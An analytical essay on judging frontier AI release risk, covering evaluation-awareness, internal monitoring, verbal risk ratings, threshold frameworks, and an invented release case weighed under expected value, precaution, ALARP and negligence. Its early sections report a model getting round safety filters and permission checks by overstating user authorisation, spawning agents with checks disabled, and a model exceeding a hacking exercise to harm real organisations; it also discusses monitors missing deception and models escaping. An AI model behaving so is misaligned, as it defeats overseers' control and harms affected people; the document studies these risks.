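This method can expose a model's suspicion that it is being tested, even if the model never mentions it. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the suspicion made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a good objection because a model that recognises tests but behaves the same anyway would be no problem for testers. Anthropic could learn more by running the same scenarios with and without a clue that they are tests. Even then, researchers would mostly find the concepts they knew how to look for, so an inspection that finds nothing wrong can't rule out an aim that their tools can't detect.

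### Use inside the company

Before release, Anthropic's staff use a new model for ordinary work while automated systems monitor it, which gives the model less reason to suspect a test. During this period, Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored responses, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. The monitoring detected no overtly malicious actions or long-running deception.

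A rate just under 0.01 percent would still mean almost 100 cases in a million responses. Finding no long-running deception is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the rule of three assumes that monitors catch every failure. If they catch only one deception in ten, the rule's upper limit on the failure rate becomes ten times higher, and if a model can always evade them, a clean record sets no upper limit.

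Anthropic's search for past incidents shows that a company can easily miss a failure in its own records. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. The fourth dated from January 2026, but the company found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. It is far better evidence than the first search, but it relies on one Claude model to recognise misconduct by others.

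### Outside evaluators

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. Outside evaluators do not profit from a release and may try something the company has not thought of. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic gives the public version. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

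The rate of about one in five does not apply to ordinary use, because most people don't ask a model to hack anything and the public version has safeguards. But the model did harm outside the test, and the company's own assessment had not led it to expect this much trouble. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misalignment causes a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". It said the recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests had made it more uncertain.

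### Ratings in words

Anthropic has rated this risk in words since its first trial report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which METR reviewed independently.

| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
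| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Low |

The summary of the June system card originally gave the rating as "low". Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" on 25 June to match the detailed section. The error was minor, but someone who read only the summary had no figure to check the rating against.

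Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes likelihood in words, through a chain of claims. One is that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that if a model did have it, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

People can agree with both claims and still disagree a great deal about the risk. Suppose "very unlikely" means between 1 and 5 percent, and "somewhat likely" means between 50 and 70 percent. These are invented figures, not Anthropic's. The chance that a model has the hidden flaw and the safeguards are inadequate is then between

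1% × 30% = 0.3% and 5% × 50% = 2.5%

The true risk would be lower, because such a model might never attempt anything catastrophic or might lack the ability. But the choice of numbers alone changes the result eightfold.

Anthropic bases its "very unlikely" judgment on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. It considers no single kind strong enough to support the judgment alone, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether the four are independent. Suppose the initial chance of a hidden flaw is 20 percent and each kind of evidence divides the odds by three. All four together reduce the chance to about 0.3 percent, but if two are worthless because models recognise tests, it falls only to about 2.7 percent. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that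 models may recognise tests and that dangerous abilities may appear suddenly as models grow.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively accepts the "low" rating for the newest models, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he calls Anthropic's assessments "a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment call. He adds that this usually leads to good decisions. He disagrees with Anthropic about a different risk, the automation of AI research. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, and Mowshowitz thinks the company should have found that the model crossed the company's threshold for this risk.

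None of this gives a regulator a probability of catastrophe for a particular release, because one reader could take "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another could take it to mean 1 in a million.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

American aviation rules set a *risk threshold*, a direct limit on risk. Failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly use *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they must add safeguards. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has one threshold for a model that could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and a higher one for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed the first but not the second.

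OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act, also starts from capabilities.

| Document | What calls for stronger safeguards | When the developer may accept the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Ability to help make weapons or to automate AI research | After assessing the risk and the safeguards, and publishing its findings |
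| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | "High" or "critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | When safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research | When the company's review finds that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level |
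| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Risk tiers that the developer defines, at least partly by capabilities | When the developer judges the risk acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty |

Under every document in the table, the developer is the first to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and none of the documents sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. The EU code comes closest to requiring one, because developers must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may give these estimates in words such as "low". The code also lets developers define a tier partly by a model's *propensities*, meaning what it tends to do. This matters for alignment because two models can be equally able to deceive people while only one tends to do so.

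The main reason to use capability thresholds is that developers can test capabilities before release, whereas the risk also depends on people and events they can't observe. If 100 people a year tried to make a weapon with a model's help, and the model gave each a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of a successful attack would be about 10 percent a year. Safeguards that stopped 99 percent of the attempts would cut it to about 0.1 percent. Tests on volunteers might roughly estimate each person's chance of success, but they can't show whether 10 people or 1,000 would try, and developers might not find that out until after an attack.

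The risk from misalignment also depends on capability, since a weak model with bad aims can do little damage. Anthropic withheld an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its large jump in capabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's statement that this was both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because a model that misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but does ten times as much damage each time has five times the expected damage.

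The case for risk thresholds is that people ultimately care about harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticises capability thresholds because they use ability as a stand-in for risk and often leave out the circumstances in which a model will operate, such as who might attack and with what help. A developer with no specific accident in mind also finds it hard to explain why a safeguard is strong enough. The paper notes that developers' frameworks cover what a model can access less systematically than what it can do. Connecting a model to a company's payment system or a laboratory's equipment could change the risk without changing any test score.

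According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months. The company then revised its earlier risk rating for that period. The model's capabilities had not changed, but the risk had been higher than the company thought.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes proposals to combine the two approaches. A developer would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then use accident scenarios to work out which capabilities would push risk above that limit and how good the safeguards must be. In the weapon example, a limit of 0.1 percent a year would require safeguards that stop at least 99 percent of attempts. The estimate of 100 attempts would still be a guess, but outsiders could see and challenge it, which is better than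 leaving it hidden inside a capability threshold. The combined approach would help less with alignment, because researchers don't have a reliable estimate of even the first number, the chance that the model has bad aims.

Developers could also state in advance which result would stop a release. Mowshowitz asks for this for biology, where Mythos 5.2 scored somewhat higher than earlier models but Anthropic judged it to be below the upper threshold. Without a fixed figure, the risk can rise gradually from one model to the next. Some European transport regulators partly avoid this by requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing one. For AI, though, if even the safest existing model posed too much risk, that rule would still allow a new model to pose as much.

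### Which releases a developer can take back

Anthropic had to withdraw two models that it hosted on 12 June 2026, three days after release, because of an American export-control directive (Bike4Mind, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*). According to the blogger paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), Fable 5 came back in July with the same weights, but a filter now passed the hardest tasks to an older model. A developer can therefore withdraw a model it hosts or change its safeguards. It can do neither to copies of the weights that people have downloaded, and those people can remove the safeguards.

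| Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | What it may be unable to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | Stop using the model or retrain it | Break-ins during tests, or flaws the model has put into the company's software |
| Approved organisations | Also end their access | Harm the model did on their systems |
| Anyone, through the developer's computers | Also add filters for everyone or switch the model off | Harm to the public, or plans and code that users have saved |
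| Anyone who downloads the weights | Publish a safer version and ask people to switch | The existence of the copies |

Switching off a hosted model stops new harm only if the developer notices the problem in time and still has the only copies. If a thief stole the weights, or the model copied them to another computer, it would be as hard to recall as a downloadable model. Withdrawing a model also causes more disruption as more hospitals, banks and governments depend on it, so a developer may hesitate even when it can act.

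The break-ins show that harm can begin before public release. Anthropic's Risk Report considers a catastrophe less likely from outside use than from use inside the company. Internal use is a serious risk partly because staff use models to help build the next ones. A misaligned model might do that work badly on purpose or pass on its own aims, and the effects might appear only later. The report assesses irreversible threats from internal use separately and judges that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also reviews models before its staff start using them, and for these dangers that review matters more than the decision to release a model publicly.

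### Caution that developers ask of their models

Anthropic also tries to limit irreversible harm by asking Claude, in the written guidance it uses to train the model, to be willing to accept a worse expected outcome in return for less spread between good and bad results.

Suppose an agent could tidy a company's database on its own, with a 95 percent chance of saving ten hours of work and a 5 percent chance of permanently deleting records that took 100 hours to compile. The expected saving is 4.5 hours. If the agent stops to ask the user, it is certain to save four hours. Under Anthropic's guidance it should ask, even though going ahead would save more hours on average.

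This guidance is sensible for a model that may have misunderstood its instructions, particularly when the user can quickly correct the mistake. Many copies of a model may also make the same error at once, which makes rare losses more serious than they would be for a single human employee. The guidance applies to Claude's actions, not to Anthropic's decisions about whether to release a model, and it depends on the training having worked.

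## One release decision judged by each test

Suppose a developer has finished a frontier model that could speed up medical research, but does not know whether the model is aligned. The developer can release it now, release it after six months of looking for faults, or never release it. The numbers in this case are invented to show how the tests work.

### The invented case

If the developer releases the model now, there is a probability *p* that it kills all 8 billion people. The evidence shows only that *p* lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. If nothing goes wrong, the model's discoveries save 160,000 lives a year for twelve and a half years, or 2 million in all. By then, doctors would have found the same cures without it. The benefit is fairly modest because the model prevents only about one in 400 of the deaths that now occur each year.

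Waiting six months costs 80,000 of those lives but halves *p*, because researchers find and repair some faults. Never releasing the model saves nobody and adds no risk. The expected number of lives saved, minus the expected number lost, is:

release now: 2,000,000 − 8,000,000,000 × *p*

wait, then release: 1,920,000 − 4,000,000,000 × *p*

| Value of *p* | Release now | Wait six months, then release | Never release |
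|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in a million | 1,992,000 | 1,916,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,920,000 | 1,880,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,520,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −6,000,000 | −2,080,000 | 0 |

### Expected value

Waiting leads to 80,000 deaths and prevents an expected 4 billion × *p*, so it is better than releasing now if *p* is above 2 in 100,000. Releasing after the wait is better than never releasing if *p* is below 4.8 in 10,000. Both break-even points lie inside the range, so the evidence is compatible with all three choices.

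Someone who wants a single answer has to average *p* over the range, and the result depends on how they weight the values. If every value between the two ends is equally likely, the average is about 5 in 10,000, and never releasing is slightly better than waiting. If *p* is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 in a million as between 100 and 1,000 in a million, the average is closer to 1.4 in 10,000, and waiting is clearly best. Nothing known about the model gives a reason to prefer one average over the other.

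The benefit is also a guess. If the model could prevent a tenth of all deaths, waiting six months would lead to about 3 million more deaths, and releasing now would be best at any risk up to nearly 8 in 10,000. If the benefits were larger still, the acceptable risk could be much higher than any risk in this case. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

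### Precaution

A cautious decision-maker might judge each option by the worst credible value of *p*, which is 1 in 1,000. At that value, the expected result is −6 million lives for releasing now, −2.08 million for waiting and 0 for never releasing, so never releasing is the best option. Stewart's two-step procedure gives the same answer. The first step removes no options, because each is best for some value of *p* in the range, and the second step compares their worst expected results.

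Hurwicz's rule divides the weight between the worst figure and the best. Someone who gives the worst figure between 2 and 48 percent of the weight would wait, and only someone who gives it more than 48 percent would never release.

This case also doesn't fit Gardiner's conditions for maximin well, because most people would care a lot about gaining 2 million lives above the guaranteed minimum. The European Commission's version of the precautionary principle calls for proportionate and provisional measures, so a six-month wait followed by a review fits it better than a permanent ban.

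Never releasing wins partly because the case assumes that withholding the model is safe. Bostrom rejects that assumption for superintelligence, arguing that every path has its own hazards and that advanced AI could help people counter dangers such as new biological weapons. Suppose that without the model, humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in an engineered pandemic over the next ten years, and that releasing the model would remove this danger. Never releasing then has an expected result of −8 million lives. Waiting six months leaves people exposed to the danger for that time, which adds an expected 400,000 deaths and brings the worst figure for waiting to −2.48 million. Waiting is therefore best, and never releasing is worse than releasing now.

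Waiting becomes better than never releasing once the pandemic risk exceeds about 2.7 in 10,000. Strict maximin, which ignores probabilities, can no longer choose between the options, because the worst outcome of each is extinction. But a developer who wants to sell a model has a motive to find dangers that only the model can prevent, so a regulator should ask for as much evidence of the pandemic risk, and of the model's ability to remove it, as of the misalignment risk.

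### The ALARP limits

HSE's limits are for yearly risks, so applying them means treating *p* as each person's yearly risk of death, as if the developer released one such model every year. The lowest value in the range, 1 in a million, is on the edge of what HSE calls broadly acceptable, while the highest is ten times its limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. Waiting would bring the risk within the limit if *p* was no more than 2 in 10,000. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE told its inspectors that a company must reduce a risk above the limit almost irrespective of cost.

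HSE's limit for industrial disasters, scaled up to 8 billion deaths, is about 1.25 in a trillion, and every value in the range exceeds it. Even if researchers could halve the risk every six months, a model that started at 1 in a million would need ten years to meet the limit, and 1.6 million of the 2 million patients would have died by then. A model that started at 1 in 1,000 would need fifteen years, by which time releasing it would no longer have any benefit.

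HSE has a third standard, for new buildings near chemical plants. It advises planning authorities against most new housing where a resident's yearly risk of death would be above 10 in a million, and does not object on safety grounds where it would be below 1 in a million. HSE can be this strict because refusing permission for new houses costs less than making existing ones safer. An unreleased model resembles an unbuilt house, and a regulator applying this standard would oppose its release if *p* was above 1 in 100,000. But withholding the model would lead to 2 million deaths, while nobody dies because a housing estate is built somewhere else.

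### Whether a life can be grossly disproportionate to a life

If the risk is within the limit that the regulator applies, the developer still has to adopt any safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Waiting costs 80,000 lives and saves an expected 4 billion × *p*. With a disproportion factor of ten, the developer may refuse to wait only if

80,000 > 10 × 4,000,000,000 × *p*

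which means that *p* must be below 2 in a million. This is a tenth of the break-even point for expected value. At a risk of 5 in a million, for example, the developer would have to let 80,000 patients die in order to save an expected 20,000 people.

The factor was designed for cases like *Edwards*, where the sacrifice was money, time or trouble, and the court had a good reason to make a mine owner spend more on safety than a plain calculation required. If the sacrifice is lives instead, a factor of ten means that a patient who dies waiting for a cure counts a tenth as much as a person killed by the model.

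HSE told its inspectors that if a safeguard transfers risk to other people, the company should subtract the added risk from the safeguard's benefit before comparing that benefit with the cost. For example, storing a dangerous substance in small drums instead of a large tank makes the neighbours safer but endangers the workers who change the drums. The developer could likewise subtract the patients' deaths from the benefit of waiting, which would then be positive only if *p* was above 2 in 100,000.

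It is uncertain whether British law would let the developer make this subtraction. HSE limits it to risks that the company controls, and the developer controls the release date but not the diseases. If HSE's rule about railway passengers who switch to driving applied, the developer would leave out the patients and count only its own lost profit, which is £10 billion in the table. The table uses a value of £2 million per life and a factor of ten throughout.

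| How the developer treats patients who die during the wait | Waiting is compulsory if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out and counts only its lost profit | About 1 in 8 million |
| Counts them as part of the sacrifice | About 2 in a million |
| Subtracts them from the benefit of waiting | About 2 in 100,000 |

Leaving the patients out makes the wait compulsory throughout the range. In *Looking Beyond ALARP*, the chemical engineer Kletz (2004) objects to this kind of accounting because a company can make its own site safer while making everyone less safe overall. His employer, ICI, used to move a chemical 200 miles by road as a dilute solution. A concentrated form would have been much cheaper to move, but it was corrosive and might injure someone if a tanker ruptured. Some of Kletz's colleagues thought ICI should keep moving the dilute solution because it could afford to. Kletz calculated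 that moving the concentrate instead would prevent about one death in an ordinary road accident every twelve years, and ICI switched. He concedes that, strictly speaking, the company had not done everything reasonably practicable to prevent injuries from a spill.

Kletz would keep ALARP but add a check on whether a safeguard increases safety overall. Inspecting pipelines by helicopter passes, because engineers found that the inspections prevented more harm than the flights caused. The six-month wait passes if *p* is above 2 in 100,000.

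Kletz's check seems right for a choice between two groups of people who might die. If the reason for the factor of ten is that extinction is worse than 8 billion separate deaths, it would be clearer to count extinction as a larger loss. Counting it as 80 billion deaths makes waiting best above 2 in a million, as the factor of ten does, but also makes never releasing best above 4.8 in 100,000 instead of 4.8 in 10,000. Another defence of the factor is that developers may exaggerate how many lives their products will save. An independent estimate of the benefit would deal with that more directly.

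### Negligence

Hand's formula gives the same break-even point as expected value if a court counts lives on both sides. The developer should wait if *p* is above 2 in 100,000. But an injured person would have to prove that *p* was above that level, and there is not enough evidence to do so.

English courts also consider what the defendant was trying to achieve. In *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954), a woman was trapped under a heavy vehicle a few hundred yards from a fire station, and the only lorry fitted to carry a lifting jack was out. Firemen loaded the jack unsecured onto another lorry, and when the driver braked, it slid and badly injured one of them. His lawyer argued that the officer in charge should have called another station, which would have taken about ten minutes longer. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim. Lord Justice Denning said that saving life justifies considerable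 risk, but that the fireman would have won if a commercial enterprise had taken the same risk without an emergency.

A developer could cite *Watt* if it released a model early to save patients, although it would also be making a profit. But Denning also thought that even fire engines and ambulances should not run red lights, because the danger is too great. The firemen in *Watt* were willing to ride with the jack, whereas most people the model might kill, like the other drivers at a junction, have not agreed to the risk.

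The FRONTIER Act's test, which compares a model's anticipated benefits with its catastrophic risk, would be easier to pass. Releasing now would pass at any risk below 2.5 in 10,000, because the bill's definition does not require a comparison with waiting.

### The verdicts side by side

The table shows the decision each test would lead to if *p* had a particular value, except for the worst-figure rule, which uses the whole range of values.

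| Test | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Release now | Release now | Wait | Never release |
| Precaution, using the worst figure in the range | Never release | Never release | Never release | Never release |
| ALARP, individual limit and factor of ten | Release now | Wait | Wait | Never release |
| ALARP, scaled group limit | Never release | Never release | Never release | Never release |
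| Negligence, if *p* could be proved | Release now | Release now | Wait | Never release |

The negligence verdict in the last column assumes that a court would treat withholding the model as a possible precaution. The ALARP verdicts follow British regulators' practice of using the limits to decide whether to withhold it. If ALARP also required the developer to treat withholding as a safeguard and apply the factor of ten to it, it would forbid release above a risk of 4.8 in 100,000.

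### If the wait teaches nothing, or keeps teaching

If six months of testing does not reduce the risk, the only effect of waiting is the loss of 80,000 lives. By expected value, releasing now is then best up to a risk of 2.5 in 10,000, and never releasing is best above that. ALARP no longer requires the wait, because the testing has no safety benefit to justify the lives lost.

A wait does not have to be very productive to be worthwhile, though. If it removes a fraction *f* of the risk, it is better than releasing now when

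*f* > 1 in 100,000 ÷ *p*

If the risk is 1 in 1,000, a six-month wait is justified if it removes at least 1 percent of that risk. At 1 in 10,000, the wait has to remove at least 10 percent, and below 1 in 100,000, even a perfect repair would not justify it.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much protection safety research produces. In Gan's main scenario, which relies on a forecasting group's judgments, researchers using all of a developer's computing power could halve the danger in 2.9 months. At about half that productivity, they would need the six months that the invented case assumes. At about a quarter, six months would remove only 29 percent of the risk, and the break-even point for waiting would rise from 2 to about 3.4 in 100,000. The decision is therefore less sensitive to the speed of research than to *p*,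 which could vary a thousandfold.

Waiting can also carry risk. Gan separates the danger of using a model, which grows every month, from the danger of moving to a more capable one, which does not depend on how long the move takes. Suppose the developer's staff use the model during the six months, and this carries a quarter of the risk of releasing it. The wait would then lower the total risk by only a quarter, and would be worthwhile only if the risk of release were above 4 in 100,000.

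If research keeps reducing the risk, the developer can delay release more than once. Suppose each further six months halves the remaining risk but leads to another 80,000 deaths. The developer should then keep waiting until the risk falls below 2 in 100,000. Starting from 1 in 1,000, this takes three years. The delay leads to 480,000 deaths, and the remaining risk adds an expected 125,000. Releasing then still saves about 1.4 million lives on net, which is much better than never releasing.

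A three-year wait is also the best choice for someone who goes by the worst figure in the range. Never releasing was the best choice under that rule only because the developer could wait just once. But if *p* is really 1 in a million, waiting three years would lead to about 470,000 more deaths than releasing the model at once. The reasoning fails if research stops making progress after the first few repairs.

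### A staged release

Instead of keeping the model to itself, the developer could run it on its own computers and give access to a limited group of hospitals and laboratories for six months. Suppose this saves half the patients who would otherwise die during the wait. Suppose also that it exposes the world to a tenth of the release risk, and that the developer finds as many faults as it would by testing alone. The total risk is then six-tenths of *p*, and the expected result is:

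1,960,000 − 4,800,000,000 × *p*

A staged release is the best option if *p* is between 1.25 and 5 in 100,000. Below that range, the developer should release the model to everyone, and above it, waiting without any outside use is better. If hospitals found enough faults missed by the developer's own tests to cut the risk to a quarter of its original level, staging would be better than waiting at every value of *p*.

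The case for staging depends on whether the developer could stop a disaster that began in one hospital. A model that gives bad medical advice does less harm if fewer people use it. But a model that is trying to escape may need only one opportunity, so the first stage could be as dangerous as a full release while saving fewer patients. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot stage the release, because the first hospital to download them can pass them on.

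### A rival who releases first

Suppose a rival is a year behind and its model will be twice as dangerous, but it will release the model only if the developer has not released one by then. If the developer never releases, everyone faces the rival's model. At the worst figure, never releasing gives −14.2 million lives and waiting gives −2.08 million, so even the most cautious decision-maker waits six months and then releases. If the rival were only a month behind, it would release first if the developer waited, and releasing now would be best at every value of *p*.

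The length of the lead therefore limits how long the developer can wait. Gan cites an estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those figures, a six-month wait might preserve the lead, but the three-year wait would not.

These results assume that the developer's release would stop the rival's. If the rival will release anyway, its model will save most of the same patients, so the developer can count only the lives saved in the year before the rival arrives. That reduces the benefit from 2 million lives to 160,000, against an added risk of 8 billion × *p* lives. If *p* is above 2 in 100,000, the developer should then not release at all. A rival's plan to release can therefore be a reason to hurry or to hold back, depending on whether the developer's release would stop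 it.

Two developers can both go ahead even when they would be better off if neither did. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) describes a model by Tan in which both companies race even though the prize is worth less than nothing once the risk is counted. The expected loss from misalignment is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when each compares leading with following. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) proves that when two rivals take time to notice each other's cheating, racing by both is always an equilibrium, so neither gains by slowing down alone. They can sustain mutual restraint however slow detection is, but only if the danger is high enough compared with the profit from a more capable model. A 1 in 1,000 risk may be too small to restrain two companies, even though either release would take more lives than it saves.

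Governments may not be more careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The ALARP verdict doesn't depend on how dangerous the rival's model is, because a company is responsible only for its own undertaking.

### Counting future generations

If the harm from extinction also includes the loss of the 10 quadrillion future people in the estimate Häggström cites, never releasing is best whenever the risk of extinction is above about 4 in 10 billion. That threshold is far below the lowest value in the range.

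This assumes that future people gain nothing from the model. Suppose instead that releasing it would remove a 2 in 1,000 chance of extinction from other causes, spread evenly over ten years. Never releasing is then the worst choice across the whole range, because it leaves a larger risk of extinction than the model creates. Waiting six months adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk from other causes but halves *p*, so waiting is best if *p* is above 2 in 10,000 and releasing now is best if it is below. Once future people are counted, the 2 million patients barely affect the decision, which depends on how two small chances of extinction compare, and no one can measure either.

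The next table collects these results. It gives *p* in chances per million, from 1 to 1,000. The ALARP column uses the individual limit and a factor of ten.

| Assumption | Expected value | Precaution, using the worst figure | ALARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | Now up to 20, wait up to 480, never above | Never | Now up to 2, wait up to 200, never above |
| The model would prevent a 1 in 1,000 pandemic risk | Now up to 120, wait above | Wait | As in the original case |
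| Testing teaches nothing | Now up to 250, never above | Never | Now up to 100, never above |
| Each further six months halves the risk | Wait until the risk falls to 20 | Wait three years | Wait until the risk falls to 2 |
| The developer can stage the release | Now up to 12.5, stage up to 50, wait up to 480, never above | Never | Now up to 1.25, stage up to 5, wait up to 200, never above |
| A more dangerous rival is a year behind and can be forestalled | Now up to 20, wait above | Wait | As in the original case |
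| Future people count but gain nothing | Never | Never | Wait up to 200, never above |

### Disagreements about facts and about values

In the original case, all five tests in the table of verdicts reject an immediate release if *p* is above 20 in a million, though the FRONTIER Act's test would allow one up to 250 in a million. A regulator confident that *p* was above 20 in a million could refuse the release without choosing between those five tests. The developer could not show by trial that *p* was below 20 in a million, since the rule of three would require 150,000 independent releases without a catastrophe. It would need an argument from theory or design, such as evidence that the model lacks the ability to do so much damage.

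The tests differ more about whether to release the model after the wait. Some of this disagreement is about how to act when *p* is unknown, so better evidence would reduce it. If researchers learned that *p* was exactly 10 in a million, the worst figure and the average would be the same, and the rules that use them would both favour releasing now.

Even with perfect knowledge, ALARP with a factor of ten would still require the wait at a risk of 10 in a million. That disagreement is about whether it is acceptable to let 80,000 patients die to save an expected 40,000 other people. No experiment can settle that, or whether people who might never be born should count.

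Choosing what to count is also a matter of values. The case treats all deaths alike, but many of the patients might be old. Suppose they had ten years left on average, and the whole population had the 40 years that Bostrom assumes. Counting years of life instead of lives would then make the benefit a quarter as large. Waiting would be better than releasing now at risks above 5 in a million, and never releasing would be best at risks above 120 in a million.

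Three of the questions are factual: how much the wait reduces the risk, how many patients the model would save, and what a rival would do. It may not be possible to answer them in time. The estimates at the ends of the range are harder to classify. Whether good evidence supports an expert's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is a factual question, but how much evidence it needs before a regulator must take it seriously depends on whether false alarms or missed dangers are worse.

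Someone who would never release the model and someone who would release it in six months can both agree to wait those six months without first settling whether to release it afterward. They may still disagree then, but they will know whether the testing found anything.
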